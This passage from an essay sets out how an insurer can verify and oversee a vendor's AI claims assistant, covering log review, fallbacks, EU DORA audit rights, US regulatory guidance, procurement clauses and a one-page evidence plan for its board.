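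Logs let the insurer search all its real traffic for rare failures. Two million conversations of about 500 tokens each take up roughly four gigabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. At €1 per million tokens, an AI model could read them all for €1,000. If it flagged one in 1,000, people would need about 67 hours to read the 2,000 flagged transcripts. Even if the model recognised only half the cases of encouragement to self-harm, it would find about ten a year. Because it would find them after the conversation, the insurer should run it daily and have someone phone the claimant.

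Automated review finds only the kinds of mistakes it was set up to detect, so claims handlers should also read about 100 random conversations a week. This takes about 170 hours a year and could reveal a new kind of mistake, such as wrong advice after a change in the law. The transcripts can contain claimants' medical and financial details, so the insurer must limit who reads them and how long it keeps them.

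If the assistant changes four times a year, the tests, log reviews and incident searches take about 760 hours, slightly less than half of one full-time job. This doesn't count the staff who take over from the assistant.

### A fallback that staff have tried

A fallback protects the insurer if the model fails, the provider withdraws it or someone has to switch it off. Such failures are common enough to plan for. The first annual review under the EU's technology rules for finance found that third parties cause a third of ICT failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

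The insurer could not send everyone to the telephone line, because the assistant handles about 5,500 conversations a day and answering them at ten minutes each would take more than 120 people. If one conversation in ten is urgent, 12 people could handle those while the other customers filled in a web form. The insurer can test this by switching the assistant off for one morning a year. The main cost is keeping 12 trained people available, perhaps from other departments.

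A second AI model could replace more of the lost capacity, but it needs its own tests and may depend on the same cloud company. The European Central Bank has warned that reliance on a few AI providers could spread shared risks through the financial system, as EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports. Neither kind of fallback helps with an unnoticed fault, because nobody knows to switch to the fallback.

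### What European finance law adds

Most of these contract terms have some legal backing in finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, investment firms and all but the smallest insurers. It governs how they handle technology failures, cyberattacks and technology suppliers.

If a supplier's technology supports a "critical or important" function, DORA requires the contract to set performance targets, contingency plans and an exit period. The supplier must tell the insurer about developments that could seriously affect its service. The insurer, an auditor it appoints and its regulator must also have the right to enter the supplier's premises and to inspect and audit the supplier. Claims handling probably counts as an important function, but answering only general questions through a chatbot may not. EU rules on subcontracting extend the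 audit rights down the chain, so on paper the insurer could audit the model provider through the software firm.

DORA's detailed rules allow pooled audits, in which several financial companies share one audit team, because hundreds of separate inspections would burden everyone. Companies can also use certificates, but for important functions they can't rely on certificates alone indefinitely.

Financial companies use these audit rights with cloud providers. Deutsche Börse and other European firms formed the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group to audit providers jointly, and both Google and Amazon have announced completed audits. This is good evidence that very large suppliers will admit inspectors when enough regulated customers ask together. No comparable audit of a specialist AI lab appears to be public. A group of insurers that use the same model provider could request one together.

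DORA also lets EU regulators supervise the most important technology suppliers directly. They choose these suppliers partly from registers of financial companies' technology contracts (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The first list had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI are not on it, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that some had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable.

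The supervisor of a designated company can demand information, inspect the company, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose financial penalties. Its reach over American companies may be limited. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that control over cloud providers could be weak even though the list includes some companies' EU subsidiaries.

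Supervisors may already be able to scrutinize the labs indirectly. Morgan Lewis' *EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) suggests that they could look more closely at a designated company's suppliers by examining how it subcontracts. Amazon and Google both sell Anthropic's models, so a supervisor could ask how the two companies would cope with an Anthropic outage.

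DORA aims to keep services running and secure. Supervision under it should improve the evidence on outages and stolen data, and perhaps on how well a lab guards its model weights. It probably won't establish how often a model encourages self-harm. The insurer also remains responsible for its own suppliers, even those on the list.

### What US bank guidance leaves out

American bank regulators have long dealt with models whose makers won't reveal how the models work, such as purchased credit scores. In April 2026 three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on these risks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* notes that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methods, but still recommends that it learn how the vendor designed the model, what data went into it and how well it performs. The bank's own staff or outside experts should validate the model.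 The bank should also keep comparing the model's results with real outcomes, and justify and record any changes it makes to the model to suit its business.

The insurer could copy most of this by comparing the assistant's answers about cover with the decisions that claims handlers later made. It would have more trouble learning about the data.

The guidance does not apply to such an assistant, even at a bank, because the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announces plans for a request for information on how banks use AI.

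In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic AI. Under it, controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, even if the technology is simple. A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This supports putting more effort into checking the assistant's permissions than into studying its architecture. However, the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

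Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that examiners now routinely ask banks about AI governance, vendor risk and "kill switches". A bank that has practised switching off its chatbot will have a better answer than one that only has a policy for doing so.

### What the US government can demand

The US federal government is one of the few customers large enough to set its own contract terms. Under a 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-22, agencies' AI contracts must protect against lock-in to one supplier and must bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In December 2025 the White House also told agencies buying language models to request documents such as the usage policy and a model or system card. A deployer such as an insurer can read most of these documents on the provider's website.

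The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, proposed going further in March 2026. Its draft clause would have made contractors disclose every AI system they used to perform a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) adds that the clause also covered performance standards and change management, and would have overridden the seller's own commercial terms on AI. No small software firm could get a leading provider to agree to have its terms overridden.

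Suppliers objected, and in June the GSA proposed a narrower version. PilieroMazza explains that it applies only where a language model processes government data, though it places more detailed duties on the contractors it covers. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says the new text exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties and gives contractors a chance to fix a breach before losing the contract. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement gave the views of companies that sell to the government in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

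Even this buyer has therefore had to compromise over trade secrets. The insurer can still adopt the useful parts, especially disclosure of the AI in use and control over changes, because the software firm can grant both without the provider's permission.

### A one-page plan for the insurer

The insurer's board needs to see which claims about the assistant have good evidence. The plan below uses invented results and sorts the claims by who has checked them.

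| Who checked | Claim | Evidence | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer | Answers about cover are accurate | 25 of 500 were wrong | Sends disputed questions to staff until errors fall below 2% |
| The insurer | Distressed claimants are offered a helpline and a person | No failures in 3,000 tests | Repeats the tests after every change |
| The insurer | The assistant can't refuse or close claims | Staff tried it on the live system | Tries again after every change |
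| The insurer | Urgent claims continue without the assistant | One morning's shutdown | Repeats it every year |
| Somebody else | The software firm protects transcripts | A SOC 2 Type 2 report that leaves out the model provider | Asks for the provider's report |
| Somebody else | The model version has not changed | The software firm's promise, plus monthly comparisons | Stops new releases if answers shift without explanation |
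| Somebody else | Catastrophic risk from the model is low | METR's reviews, if the model is Anthropic's | Looks for a new review when the version changes |
| Nobody outside the provider, as far as the insurer knows | The model very rarely encourages self-harm | No figure, despite a written request | Passes distressed claimants to staff and asks again at renewal |
| Nobody outside the provider, as far as the insurer knows | Data labellers had decent conditions | A general statement on the provider's website | Asks for the contractor's name and raises the matter with other insurers |

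Each line should also have a date and the responsible manager's name. One person should have the authority to switch the assistant off without calling a meeting. When the model changes, each result that depends on it lapses until somebody repeats the check.

The last two lines are the most likely to be cut before the plan reaches the board, because they make everyone look bad. They should stay, since they explain why the insurer is paying six people to talk to distressed claimants.

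### Is this plan audit theater too?

A critic could reasonably object that the insurer wrote the plan, ran the tests and wants the assistant to pass because it saves money. The insurer could file the page, change nothing and produce the page in court after an accident. Listing the unchecked claims might even make matters worse if managers treated an admitted danger as one they had dealt with.

In the Ncontracts survey, 67% of organisations with no process for managing suppliers saw the work as little more than a compliance formality, compared with 13% of those with the most mature programmes, according to GlobalFinTechSeries' *Ncontracts Releases 2026 State of Third-Party Risk Management Survey Report*. This does not show that mature programmes prevent more harm, since people who have built an elaborate programme have a motive to believe in it.

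The insurer can make its own checks harder to fake by borrowing methods used in Gujarat. Someone outside the team that runs the assistant could re-mark a random 100 of the 500 marked conversations, which would take about three hours. The insurer could also slip 20 transcripts with known faults into the set under review and count how many the reviewers find. If they find only 12, the true error rate is probably well above the reported 5%.

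It should also decide before each test what result would make it restrict the assistant. In the plan above, the assistant loses a task if 25 of 500 answers are wrong, which costs the insurer money but protects claimants. Under a weaker plan, management would respond to the same result only by noting that it was monitoring the situation. After a year, the board could ask which decisions the plan had changed. If it had changed none, and the reviewers had also missed most of the planted faults, the critic would be right.

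The objection is harder to answer for claims that only the provider can check. Asking for the self-harm rate every year doesn't by itself help claimants, so the plan has to attach a protective measure to each unanswered question or give the board a reason to stop using the assistant for that task.
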